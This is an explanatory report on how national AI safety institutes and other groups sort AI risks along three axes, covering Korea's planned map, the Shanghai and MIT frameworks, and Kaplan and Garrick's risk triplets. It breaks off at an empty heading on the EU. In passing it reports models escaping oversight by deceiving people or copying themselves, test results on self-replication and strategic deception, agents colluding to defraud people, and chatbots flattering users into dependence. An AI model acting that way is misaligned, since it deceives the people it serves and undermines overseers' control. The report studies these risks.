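# Three-dimensional AI risk mapping by national AI safety institutes

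## What an AI risk map is and why safety institutes make one

An AI risk map classifies each risk from artificial intelligence by two or more attributes, such as who causes it and when in a system's life it arises. AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that study and test the risks of advanced AI, can use these maps to help decide which risks to watch, test and report, since they cannot take on all of them.

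### The institutes and their network

The first institutes date from November 2023, when the United Kingdom hosted a summit of world leaders on AI safety. The British body, now called the AI Security Institute, describes itself as the first state-backed organisation working to make advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit, according to the EA Crux Project's wiki entry *US AI Safety Institute*. Other institutes followed, including South Korea's Korea AISI in November 2024. It evaluates the risks of AI models and systems and researches ways to prevent them.

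Some safety institutes have changed their names. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security". In June 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* presented as pro-innovation and pro-science. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The US center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence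 (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The center was using this name on 24 November 2026, when it asked for public comment on a draft document through NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK government announced the change in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven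 forward*.

The members met again in Seoul in 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers how to set an evaluation's aim, choose benchmarks, make results comparable, draw out a model's full ability, and keep proper logs. Each institute still largely has to decide for itself which risks to test for, and a map can help with that.

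### What a map is for

Safety institutes have limited resources. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, reported that CAISSI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The draft for comment came out sixteen days later. France's institute, INESIA, wrote a paper for the network on how to work within such limits. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators should first identify the decision their work will inform and what result would change the next step, then run light tests to see whether anything merits a deeper look.

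A map helps before that point by laying the candidates side by side, so that staff can notice that two risks which sound different would need the same test, or that all of last year's tests dealt with one part of the field. In October 2025 Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, told the MLex journalist Choonsik Yoo that the leading institutes were turning away from hypothetical threats and towards malicious uses of AI tools (*Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks*, 2025). With a map, an institute can say exactly which risks gain or lose attention when priorities shift like this.

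If a map records the party involved in each risk, it can also be used to divide responsibility, because that party is a candidate for addressing the risk. The Korean researchers Yoo, Noh and Cho, the last two from Korea's AI safety institute, note in *Definition and Scope of AI Safety* that Korea's 2020 national AI ethics standards already made it a major task to clarify the responsibilities of developers, service providers and users.

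Another reason to map risks is to find gaps in policy. Yoo and colleagues wanted to define the boundary of "AI safety" partly so that government could avoid duplicating existing policy and find the areas that no policy covers. They distinguish a narrow sense of the term, the technical soundness of the system itself, from a broad sense that includes misuse and harm to people after release. If a ministry adopts the narrow sense, a voice generator that works as its makers intended raises no concern, and no one is responsible for the people whom criminals defraud with it.

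A risk map can show gaps that a list cannot, because its grid includes cells for combinations that nobody has filled in, not just the risks someone thought to write down. An empty cell may mean that no such risk exists or that nobody has looked for one, so someone still has to check.

### The basic terms, in one example

In a voice-cloning fraud, a criminal might find a recording of a young woman online, use a voice generator to imitate her, and phone her father to ask him to send money at once. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the scientific evidence for governments, notes that many tools for making fake content are free or cheap, need no technical expertise and can be used anonymously. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the passage.

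The *hazard* is the source of possible harm, in this case the generator's ability to imitate a particular person. *Harm* is the damage that someone or something suffers, here the loss of the father's savings and probably of his peace of mind. Definitions differ on whether they mention psychological harm. One that Yoo and colleagues collect, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers damage to health, property and the environment, while the types of harm they list in discussing the OECD's usage also include psychological harm and damage to reputation.

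*Risk* is possible harm considered together with its likelihood and severity. The EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same way. The ISO/IEC standards define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which may be good or bad. The EU's wording suits a safety institute better because these institutes are set up to watch for harm.

*Likelihood* is the probability that the harm occurs in a stated period. The period matters because a household with a 1 per cent chance of falling victim each year has a nearly 10 per cent chance over ten years, if the years are independent. *Severity* is the size of the harm if it occurs, such as a loss of €5,000. *Exposure* is how many people or systems the hazard can reach. Voice cloning can reach almost anyone with a telephone and a relative whose voice is online, though most of them may never get a call that uses a cloned voice, and those who do may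 lose very different amounts.

An *axis*, or dimension, is one attribute by which the map sorts risks. A map might have three axes: whether someone intends the harm (yes or no), whether the system is already in use (yes or no), and who suffers the harm (a person, an organisation or society at large). These give twelve combinations (2 × 2 × 3), each called a *cell*. The fraud on the father goes in the cell for intended harm to a person from a system already in use.

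The cell does not include a *score*, which is a number or grade for how serious a risk is. The theft of €50 and the theft of a pension go into the same cell, so an official needs other information to decide which deserves attention.

### What "three-dimensional" can mean

People can attach the phrase "three-dimensional" to quite different schemes, and much confusion follows if nobody asks which one is on the table.

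One is sorting risks by three attributes, as in the imaginary map above or in the Korean institute's map of causes, stages and actors. Placing a risk means answering three separate questions, each with a label. The labels have no size, so it makes no sense to add "intended" to "in use" or to ask whether one cell is larger than its neighbour.

Scoring by three factors also uses three axes, but they are quantities, and the purpose is to rank risks. An analyst might grade cloned-voice fraud for likelihood, severity and exposure, then combine the grades into one figure, often by multiplying them. Voice fraud and a fault in hospital software could get identical grades and land on the same point, although they have different causes and different people would have to fix them. On a sorting map they would probably be far apart.

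The best-known list of three AI risk categories comes from Bengio and colleagues, who divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Having three categories does not make the list three-dimensional. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes malicious use as using AI to cause harm on purpose, malfunctions as systems failing or operating outside their intended limits, and systemic risks as broader harm to society from widespread deployment. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* lists crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks under malicious use. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and possible loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

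The scheme classifies each risk by one question, roughly "how does the harm come about?", so it has a single axis with three values. Three axes with three values each would give 27 categories. The number of headings has changed before. Yoo and colleagues, working from the interim edition of May 2024, list four, the extra one being cross-cutting risks. Removing that heading did not change the number of dimensions.

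The Korean paper's fourth heading covers such things as poor methods for assessing risk, weak understanding of how models work inside, and fast deployment that spreads damage. These conditions can make a fraud or a malfunction worse, so they apply to the risks under the other three headings and would fit more naturally on a second axis than in the same list. Cloned-voice fraud is also hard to place on a single axis. It clearly belongs under malicious use, where Yoo and colleagues put voice phishing, but if it became so common that people stopped trusting telephone calls, the result would look systemic. An analyst with a one-axis list would have to choose one heading or enter the risk twice.

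That is not a serious fault. The stated aim of the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* is to bring scientific evidence together for policymakers without making specific recommendations, and three headings are enough to organise that evidence.

### Risk as a set of triplets

The clearest account of what sorting leaves out is much older than the institutes. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, two American consultants who drew many of their examples from nuclear power, held that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each scenario then yields a triplet, and the risk is the whole set of them:

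R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ is its probability and xᵢ measures the damage.

In an invented example, a small firm faces two kinds of cloned-voice call. In s₁, the caller persuades an employee to buy €1,000 of gift cards, with a probability of 0.1 a year. In s₂, the caller imitates the director and obtains a transfer of €1,000,000, with a probability of 0.0001 a year. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* lists, alongside the triplets, a common definition of risk as probability multiplied by consequence. Under this definition, both scenarios come to €100 a year, although the firm could easily absorb the first loss and might not survive the second. Kaplan and Garrick call this definition misleading for that reason and prefer to speak of probability *and* consequence.

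When there are several scenarios, they order them by damage and add up the probabilities, starting with the worst. This gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount, which is 0.0001 for €1,000,000 and, if the two events exclude each other, 0.1001 for €1,000. Plotted, these values form a curve, which they define as the risk. The average loss, €200 a year, is only a summary of the curve. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they ultimately use a family of curves instead of a single one.

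Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the set of pairs {(sᵢ, xᵢ)}, which is the triplets without their probabilities. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is much riskier in a rowboat than in a liner because the ship is a safeguard. A family password for urgent calls is a safeguard against voice-cloning fraud. It doesn't make the voice generator any worse, but it makes the fraud less likely to succeed. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness alone as a safeguard too, such as knowing about a hole in the road around the corner.

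A sorting map contains even less than the pairs. It lists the scenarios, sᵢ, and gives each one three labels. If one axis records who suffers, the map also includes part of x, because it shows the kind of damage but not the amount. It doesn't include p. The three axes therefore don't correspond to the three parts of a triplet, and an institute that wants to use the map to estimate risk must get likelihood and severity from another source.

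Kaplan and Garrick note that each scenario sᵢ is a category, as "pipe break" covers breaks of many sizes, and that the categories should not overlap. They also respond to critics of a large reactor safety study, who had objected that the possible scenarios are endless and any list of them is therefore incomplete. They add a category called "other" for everything the analyst has not thought of, and ask what probability it should get. The analyst always has some evidence for this estimate, because anything in the category that had already happened would be on the list. A sorting map can include an "other" cell too, but without a probability the cell only records that something may be missing, whereas Kaplan and Garrick's category makes the analyst estimate how much.

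## Korea's AI Risk Map: causes, stages and actors

South Korea's AI safety institute has been working on a map that sorts AI risks by their causes, stages and actors. The most direct public account of the map comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Washington think tank that partners with the Korean institute. According to IST's *Putting Research into Policy Action*, published on 1 December 2025, the Korean institute would "soon" release the map. A limited search of the Korean institute's website and the Korean press in late 2026 found no copy, so it is unclear whether the institute has published it.

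### What IST disclosed

IST said the map would identify "distinct risk factors" and help people in Korea anticipate the hazards of rapid AI deployment. It would also give government and industry a framework for writing prevention and oversight standards for particular risks. IST's stated reasons for the project were a growing number of AI incidents and concern that people are losing control of autonomous systems.

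IST named the three axes but none of the values on them, so readers cannot place the cloned-voice fraud from the previous section in a cell of the Korean map. They know only that an analyst would have to identify what caused it, at what stage it arose, and which actor was involved. IST also did not give the number of risks, explain how staff collected them, or mention likelihood, severity or any other score.

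Even those questions can be read in several ways. The "actor" in the fraud could be the criminal who makes the call, the company that offers the voice generator, or the father who loses his savings. Police would be interested in a map of culprits, while a regulator would get more from a map of the parties able to prevent the harm. IST mentions oversight standards for industry, which weakly suggests the map is meant for regulators.

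The difficulty grows with AI agents, which run programs and use outside services on someone's behalf. In *AI Risk Is Only Beginning*, an interview by Kim Dong-won (2026), the institute's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, warned that people who never use AI can suffer from a task someone else gave it. If an agent deletes a stranger's files, the event involves the person who gave the instruction, the company that built the agent and the stranger, so a single "actor" label would leave out two of them. The director also mentioned the national university entrance exam held that day. A candidate who secretly gets answers through AI glasses gains an advantage over honest candidates, who may have had nothing to do with the technology.

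"Stages" probably means stages in the life of an AI system, though it could also mean the steps of an incident, from the first mistake to the final damage. Korea's privacy commission already sorts AI privacy risks by life-cycle stage, separating the planning and development of a system from the provision of a service, according to Asia Business Daily's *PIPC Unveils AI Privacy Risk Management Model*. Training a model on medical records without permission would create a risk at the earlier stage, and a chatbot that reveals a patient's diagnosis would create one at the later stage. No document links the commission's scheme to the institute's map, so the scheme only illustrates what a "stages" axis can look like.

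It is also somewhat unclear whether the map's entries are risks or risk factors. IST used both terms in consecutive sentences, but they mean different things. For example, the director is wary of agents that hold wider permissions than their users expect and carry on without checking. Those permissions are a risk factor because they make several harms more likely, such as a lost file or an unwanted payment. A map of risk factors might have one entry where a map of risks has a dozen, so a count of entries would mean little until the institute says which it is counting.

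### A different set of three axes

The institute's quarterly *AI Safety Forecast Report* also has three axes, which a reader could easily mistake for the map's. The report studies news coverage. For the edition on August to October 2025, Jang, Choi and colleagues picked out 232 keywords from 125 major articles and drew 849 links between those keywords.

Korea AISI's fourth forecast report (2026), which covers February to April 2026, ranks the keywords by three measures of how central each is to the network. Weighted degree adds up the strength of a word's links, eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected words, and betweenness centrality counts how often a word lies on the shortest path between two others. "Governance" ranked first on all three, which no word had done in the earlier editions. "Risk" had ranked first on two of them in August 2025.

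A group of experts then examined the results along three axes (policy and governance, industry and technology, and geopolitics) and wrote scenarios for how AI governance might develop. In one, governments, companies, independent evaluators and civil society share responsibility. None of this places a risk in a cell or estimates how serious it is. A word's rank depends on what journalists wrote about, so a danger that no newspaper had covered would score zero.

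### The lists of 2024

The earliest documented work behind the map took place at the Software Policy and Research Institute (SPRi), a Korean policy institute where several researchers were classifying AI risks before the safety institute opened. A 2024 paper by Yoo, Noh and colleagues used the same four headings as *Definition and Scope of AI Safety*, from malicious use to cross-cutting risks. The same four researchers then wrote a longer review, *A Comprehensive Review on AI Risks and Cases* (Noh, Yoo and colleagues, 2024), with money from a science ministry fund. The review covers the concept of AI safety, then types of risk, then actual cases, starting with malicious use and malfunction.

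The review set up categories and attached examples to them, which a map also needs to do. However, its categories form a single axis, so a case of malicious use appears under that heading whether the weakness came from the model's training or from the way a company sold it.

According to SPRi's summary of the review (2024), the researchers had difficulty because recent studies each classified AI risks differently, working from either past incidents or scenarios of what might happen. Even the number of kinds of risk varied from study to study. A single national map could give Korea a common classification, but it would add one more to those already in use internationally.

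These lists and the map are linked through staff. According to the paper by Yoo and colleagues, Noh and Cho had moved to the safety institute by the time they wrote *Definition and Scope of AI Safety* with Yoo, who remained at SPRi. Cho later worked on the forecast report with Minnseok Choi, the staff member who spoke for the risk map when IST announced it. Choi said he hoped IST's security expertise would help build "a more systematic and practical AI risk map". These links don't prove that the 2024 headings were kept as values on the "causes" axis, but they show that people who knew those headings well worked close to the map project.

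### The director's two lists of 2025

Kim Myuhng-joo had set out a broader project in January 2025, two months after the institute opened. Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director* reported that the institute's first mission was a "risk management system" to identify hidden AI risks, analyse them and develop countermeasures. Companies including LG, Naver and Kakao were to take part. A map could help with the first step, identifying risks, but no available document shows whether the map came out of this project.

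Slides from later that year come closer to a map. Korea AISI (2025) listed three causes of risk (defective AI, misuse and societal risk) beside three scopes of impact (safety, security and national security). An analyst could cross the two lists to get nine cells. If someone used a model to help make a chemical weapon, the cause would be misuse and the impact would presumably reach national security.

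The director's lecture of 9 September 2026 included examples that can be used to test the map's causes. Yeon Ji-an (2026) reported in *How Many Must Die to Make the News?* that, as an example of badly made AI, he described a British grading system that gave pupils from private schools higher marks than pupils from state schools. To show how people could misuse AI, he cited an experiment in which researchers used public databases to generate 40,000 toxic substances in six hours. He also warned that trust could collapse once people cannot tell real content from fake, and he called this a risk to the whole nation.

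The first two cases fit the list well. The third has the same problem as Bengio and colleagues' "systemic risks", because "societal" describes how far the damage spreads rather than what causes it. A defect caused the grading system's damage, which affected a whole year of pupils. The other list already covers spread, so an analyst who used both would partly answer the same question twice.

Another of the director's examples fits none of the three causes well. He described an "AI psychosis" in which people mistake the AI's abilities for their own, treat it as a god, or become so attached that they cannot make a decision without it. In his view, chatbots flatter users to please them. The user is not misusing the chatbot, and the company may have intended it to be this agreeable. Careful analysts could disagree about whether to call the flattery a defect, because doing so requires a definition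 of "defective" that covers products working as designed.

The slides also reproduced the levels of the EU's AI Act, which range from banned uses, through uses allowed on strict conditions, to unrestricted uses. These levels are ranked, unlike the Korean causes, and the law attaches duties to each level. Neither Korean list creates duties for anyone. Korea's scope-of-impact labels are closer to a ranking, because a threat to national security sounds more serious than a safety problem. They can't replace a severity score, though, because a safety fault that kills a hundred patients is worse than a minor leak from a ministry.

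### From two lists to three axes

The attributes changed between the slides and IST's announcement. Both include causes, but the announcement adds stages and actors and no longer lists scope of impact as a separate axis, though the institute may have folded it into one of the others.

The change suits a map meant for writing standards, because anyone drafting a rule needs to know who must follow it and at what stage of a system's life it applies. The slides included neither. If misuse of a voice generator begins with a recording that anyone can upload, a rule for the company that runs the service would be more practical than one for the laboratory that trained the model.

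Without scope, the map can put harms that differ in scope in the same cell. Suppose one company's chatbot reveals a customer's address and another's reveals the home addresses of army officers. Both leaks could have the same cause (the same defect), stage (the same period of service) and actor (the same kind of company), so they would share a cell. The slides' second list would have separated them.

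Where a risk falls on the map depends heavily on values that IST did not give. For example, Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists models that could escape human oversight, such as by deceiving people or copying themselves without consent. This would probably be a malfunction under SPRi's headings, and it would be defective AI under those in the director's slides. On the announced axes, the stage might be training, when the tendency develops, or use, when it does harm. An analyst would also have to decide whether the actor can be an AI model or must always be a person or an organisation. Other schemes allow the AI itself as a cause, as the next section describes.

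### The institute's task under Article 12

South Korea's AI safety institute opened on 27 November 2024, before the signing of the AI Basic Act, which provides its legal basis. The Act, a general law on AI, came into force in January 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Article 12 allows the science minister to run an institute that protects people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks and maintains the basis of trust in a society that uses AI.

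The 2025 slides list six tasks under Article 12: defining and analysing risks, studying policy, studying evaluation criteria and methods, studying safety technology and standards, cooperating with other countries, and supporting efforts to make AI systems safe. A risk map fits best under the first. The article does not require a map, let alone one with three axes, so the institute could change its choice of causes, stages and actors without going back to parliament.

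The institute describes its role as defining the risks that need intensive management at the national level, based on international discussions. Its examples include models that could escape oversight and models that could help someone develop, produce or acquire chemical or biological weapons. Under this standard, the institute has to judge how serious risks are before sorting them. For example, someone has to decide that chemical weapons meet the standard and that a chatbot's bad restaurant advice doesn't. If the map includes only risks that meet the standard, an empty cell could mean that the institute knows of a risk there but considers it too small. If the map includes every risk, the institute needs another way to mark national priorities.

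Placing a risk on the map would not by itself restrict any AI product. The director told ZDNet Korea that the institute does not license AI products or halt their release. It assesses risks and supplies evidence that companies and the government use to decide whether to release a product or restrict a function. He also doesn't think the institute can carry out every safety evaluation. Testing whether a model helps with dangerous chemicals takes different expertise from testing whether it makes teenagers addicted, so he wants specialist companies to do some of the work. The map could help divide that work only if its cells separated risks by the expertise they need, but two risks with the same cause, stage and actor may need quite different experts.

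The institute is also building channels that could add new entries to the map. On 12 November 2026, it and the science ministry started a scheme in which 80 members of the public report AI errors and dangerous cases. Staff check the reports, use them in evaluation and research, and share them with the companies concerned. The institute plans to open a portal where anyone can submit reports as early as the beginning of 2027. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Policy* page also lists a system for sharing what the institute learns about AI incidents and model capabilities.

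Such reports will often record the damage without its cause. If an agent pays the wrong person, the user may have given a bad instruction or the agent may have misread a good one, and the two explanations would put the incident in different places on the "causes" axis. Without a log of what the agent was told and what it then did, staff would have to guess at the cause or leave the label blank, so the director wants operators to keep such logs. He also wants a procedure for obtaining information from abroad when an incident there harms people in Korea.

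### What the defence exclusion removes

The AI Basic Act exempts AI developed and used solely for national defence or national security, but only in cases that a presidential decree designates. According to the Stimson Center, the science ministry had planned to publish drafts of the Act's decrees by the end of June 2025 but missed that deadline.

The exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than the kind of harm it causes. Software built only to choose military targets could fall outside the Act even if it endangered civilians. A commercial chatbot remains covered when a hostile government uses it to plan an attack on the power grid, because nobody built it solely for defence. The word "solely" also appears to keep the many products that both soldiers and office workers use within the Act.

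A map that the institute draws under Article 12 could therefore include many threats to national security but leave out the systems the armed forces build for themselves. The Act does not stop another part of government from studying those systems. If military targeting software is missing from the map, the reason might be the limit of the Act rather than a government judgment that the software is harmless.

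### The planned work on national security

The institute already worked on national security before its plans with IST. Its staff collect information on AI risks from a national security perspective, assess weaknesses that AI creates in national infrastructure and develop countermeasures. Korea AISI's *Organization* lists this work under the section for policy and international collaboration, while the section for safety frameworks identifies and classifies risks. Choi, who spoke about the map, worked on the policy side, which suggests that the framework section was never solely responsible for it.

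IST already had its own programme for mapping the risks and opportunities of the most advanced AI when it and the institute began discussing the main components of Korea's map in July 2025. In November a Korean delegation went to Washington, showed its progress and proposed that the two organisations map AI risks together through a "national security lens". By December the two organisations planned dedicated work on joint mapping. Steve Kelly, IST's chief trust officer, called the partnership an opportunity to see IST's work put to use "within an allied government framework".

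Neither organisation has explained how the lens would change the map. It could filter the map, keeping only the entries that matter to national security. The fraud on the father would then be removed, while a cloned voice of a general giving false orders would stay, although both have the same cause. The lens could also become a fourth axis, which would bring back something like the scope of impact from the 2025 slides. Or the partners could draw a second map, but they would then need a table matching its categories to those of the first so that officials did not count the same risk twice.

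The choice will affect which risks officials notice. A security focus would reinforce the turn towards malicious uses that the director described to MLex, since security agencies usually look for an adversary. But an AI system that balances the electricity supply could also make a bad decision in a heatwave, and the blackout may last as long as one caused by an attack. The institute's task of assessing weaknesses that AI creates in infrastructure is broad enough to cover both accidents and attacks, and a joint map that kept "causes" as a separate axis could show them side by side.

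## Other schemes that sort AI risk by three attributes

IST named the axes of Korea's map but not the values on them. Three other schemes, none made by a national AI safety institute, are better documented. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use theirs to judge whether an AI model is safe to release. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) uses another to sort risks that other people have already described. In the European Union, independent experts wrote the third for companies that supply the most advanced models.

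### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published their *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in 2025 and a second version in July 2026. "Frontier" means the most capable models of the day. The laboratory is a research organisation, and Concordia describes itself as an independent social enterprise working on AI safety and governance.

China's counterpart to a safety institute is a separate body, the China AI Development and Safety Research Network (CnAISDA). China is not among the ten members of the international network. In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted a session in Shanghai where a state telecoms academy, the laboratory and others released a set of safety commitments for the Chinese AI industry, as Wang Miao (2025) reported in *China AI Safety Commitments Framework Released*. Wang identified the academy as a member of CnAISDA and the laboratory as a participant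 in the release. The laboratory clearly works alongside CnAISDA, but it and Concordia published the framework under their own names.

The framework's three axes are deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) defines them. It is a companion document for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and Concordia wrote it with Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models.

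The *deployment environment* is where a model runs and under what limits. It covers the model's field of use, users, applicable law, infrastructure and means of oversight. The *threat source* is whoever or whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless employee, a bias in the training data, or unforeseen behaviour. The *enabling capability* is what the model must be able to do for the harm to happen. Tse and colleagues pay particular attention to "bottleneck" capabilities, which most directly determine whether someone can cause the harm.

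Suppose a group is trying to grow a dangerous virus, its experiments keep failing, and it turns to an AI model for help. The group is the threat source, and the enabling capability is the model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. If the group runs the model on its own computers, no one else can see its requests. If it has to use the model through a company's website, staff can watch for suspicious requests and close the account. The model has the same ability in both environments, but the risk is lower on the website.

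The axes have no closed lists of values, so the framework doesn't produce a fixed number of cells. The closest it comes to a set of labels is a ranking of the people who might misuse an open-weight model: ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and actors with money and computing power comparable to a model developer's. An analyst who looked at each group separately would miss how they affect one another. For example, once a professional team has removed a model's safeguards and posted the altered copy online, an ordinary user can download it without any special skill.

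The three answers describe a scenario, the first part of Kaplan and Garrick's triplet. The analyst must still estimate its likelihood and severity. Tse and colleagues intend the axes to help with both estimates, but they recommend an overall judgement rather than a separate test for each axis. They offer no formula, so two careful teams could agree on every answer and still disagree about whether to release the model.

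### Red lines, yellow lines and test results

The framework's users judge a model against two kinds of threshold, red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that a model is getting close to one. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) presented the yellow line as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, while more advanced ones would need stricter checks.

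For each area of risk, a model then falls into one of three zones. Developers can deploy a green-zone model as usual and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. The developer of a red-zone model should suspend development or deployment until the risk comes down. The zones run from mild to severe, so they work as a rough score for a model, whereas the three axes only describe how a harm could come about.

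Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports tests of 18 models available by 10 July 2025, from seven developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. In one cyber test, a model had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. In the self-replication test, an AI agent had to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision. For persuasion, researchers measured how far a model could shift the opinions of people or other models in conversation.

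| Area of risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
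| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The laboratory rated persuasion yellow because it had evidence that most models influence people effectively, but it rated biological and chemical risks yellow because it had not shown that the models were safe enough for green. It wanted a more detailed study of the biological and chemical threats before claiming more. Safety scores for cyber offence, persuasion and collusion gradually worsened in newer models.

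The laboratory did not assign a zone to collusion, in which several agents work together to defraud people, because it could not assess it from the relation between a model's capability and its risk alone. A milder version of this problem probably affects the other areas too. A test can show what a model does in testing conditions, but analysts have to imagine the threat source and the deployment environment. If they imagine the wrong scenario, a model rated green could still be dangerous in use.

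Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5 (February 2026), reassesses five of the seven areas, leaving out collusion and the biological and chemical risks. Staff used more complex cyberattack scenarios, tested newly released models on their ability to persuade other models, and studied how agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. They also tested ways to reduce the risks. The project's website, AI45Lab, still listed this version as current in April 2026.

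The zones from 2025 are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. Concordia launched a new version of a separate risk monitor in July 2026, and the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. These indices are measured differently from the laboratory's zones, so the rise does not show that any model has crossed a red line.

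### A fourth axis for open-weight models

Tse and colleagues add a fourth axis, societal resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Teaching people to spot false information, strengthening cyber defences and requiring checks on DNA orders all increase resilience. A model crosses the threshold when the danger from the other three axes is more than the society can absorb.

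On this view, the same model could be acceptable in one country and unacceptable in another. That is hard to apply to open weights, because people in both countries can download them once a developer posts them. Someone would have to decide which country's resilience counts. Very few models might pass if they were judged by the resilience of the least prepared country. If they were judged by that of the developer's own country, the people least able to cope would face a risk that nobody had assessed for them.

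Developers can check users' identities and filter their requests only while they control access to a model, so for yellow-zone models with open weights, Tse and colleagues recommend a staged or restricted release. They cite Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in 2026, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, a wider group then got access, and the company published the full weights last. They also want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced actor could get it to do after further training, which may be much worse than its behavior at release.

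### MIT's entity, intent and timing

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected the risks listed in existing documents, rather than analysing a model, and looked for a way to classify them all. The project is academic, as most of the team work at MIT FutureTech, a university research group, or the University of Queensland. The latest edition dates from March 2026.

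Their searches and first consultations with experts produced 17,288 separate records. They used machine-learning software to judge when further screening was unlikely to find anything relevant, and stopped after 7,945. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Between May 2024 and December 2025, experts recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, making 74 in total. The team extracted 1,725 categories and subcategories of risk from these documents. In June 2026, MIT's home page for the repository still listed 65 documents.

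The researchers built the causal taxonomy, which classifies risks by how they arise, by revising an existing classification until it suited the material. The taxonomy has three axes, each with three permitted values.

| Axis | Question | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Whose decision or action causes the risk? | Human, AI, other |
| Intent | Was the outcome expected by whoever pursued the goal? | Intentional, unintentional, other |
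| Timing | Does the risk occur before or after deployment? | Pre-deployment, post-deployment, other |

This is a sorting map in the strict sense, where each risk gets exactly one value on each axis. Each axis has two main values and "Other", which covers cases that are unclear or fall between the two. This gives 27 cells (3 × 3 × 3), compared with eight without "Other".

An AI system can be the entity, so a model that copies itself without consent could be labelled "AI", whereas it is still unclear whether an actor on Korea's map must be a person or an organisation. The "AI" label is less useful to a government that wants to know whom to regulate, because it doesn't show who trained the model or who gave it access to the machine it copied itself to.

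Slattery and colleagues call a risk intentional if it is an *expected* outcome of pursuing a goal, whether or not anyone wants that outcome. The chatbot described earlier flatters its users until some cannot make a decision without it. If the company expected this dependence and went ahead to keep people talking, an analyst could call the risk intentional, although no one at the company wished the users any harm. If the dependence surprised the company, the same harm would belong in another cell.

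The team could classify 1,480 of the 1,725 entries on these axes, or 86 per cent. Another 136 gave too little information, and the team discarded 87 that did not describe a risk. On the entity axis, 21 per cent of the classified risks went under "other", because the source was ambiguous about the cause or attributed the risk to people and AI acting together. Slattery and colleagues accept that choosing between human and AI causes is a simplification, since many risks arise when a person's decision interacts with a system's behaviour.

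Percentages from the 2024 edition still circulate, but they are out of date. The original search found 43 documents, just over half of the current collection.

Even the current shares reflect what people have written about AI risk, not how often harm occurs. If twenty documents list privacy as a risk, the database can contain twenty entries for it. Harm to AI systems appears in only 3 per cent of the frameworks, and risks from several AI agents interacting appear in 7 per cent. These risks may be minor, or most of the writers may not have thought about them yet.

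The team made a second classification for the type of harm, which the causal taxonomy doesn't cover. It has seven domains, including discrimination, privacy, misuse and economic damage. Cloned-voice fraud belongs in a subdomain for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Neither classification scores risks, but MIT separately surveyed 272 experts on the severity of AI risks.

The team made the repository as a common reference for researchers, auditors, companies and governments, and nobody has to approve or withdraw a model because of its place there. These groups often use one word for different risks. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a chatbot leaking its training data or to government surveillance. An institute that lists both under that word might test for the leak and believe it has dealt with surveillance too.

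### The EU's capabilities, propensities and affordances

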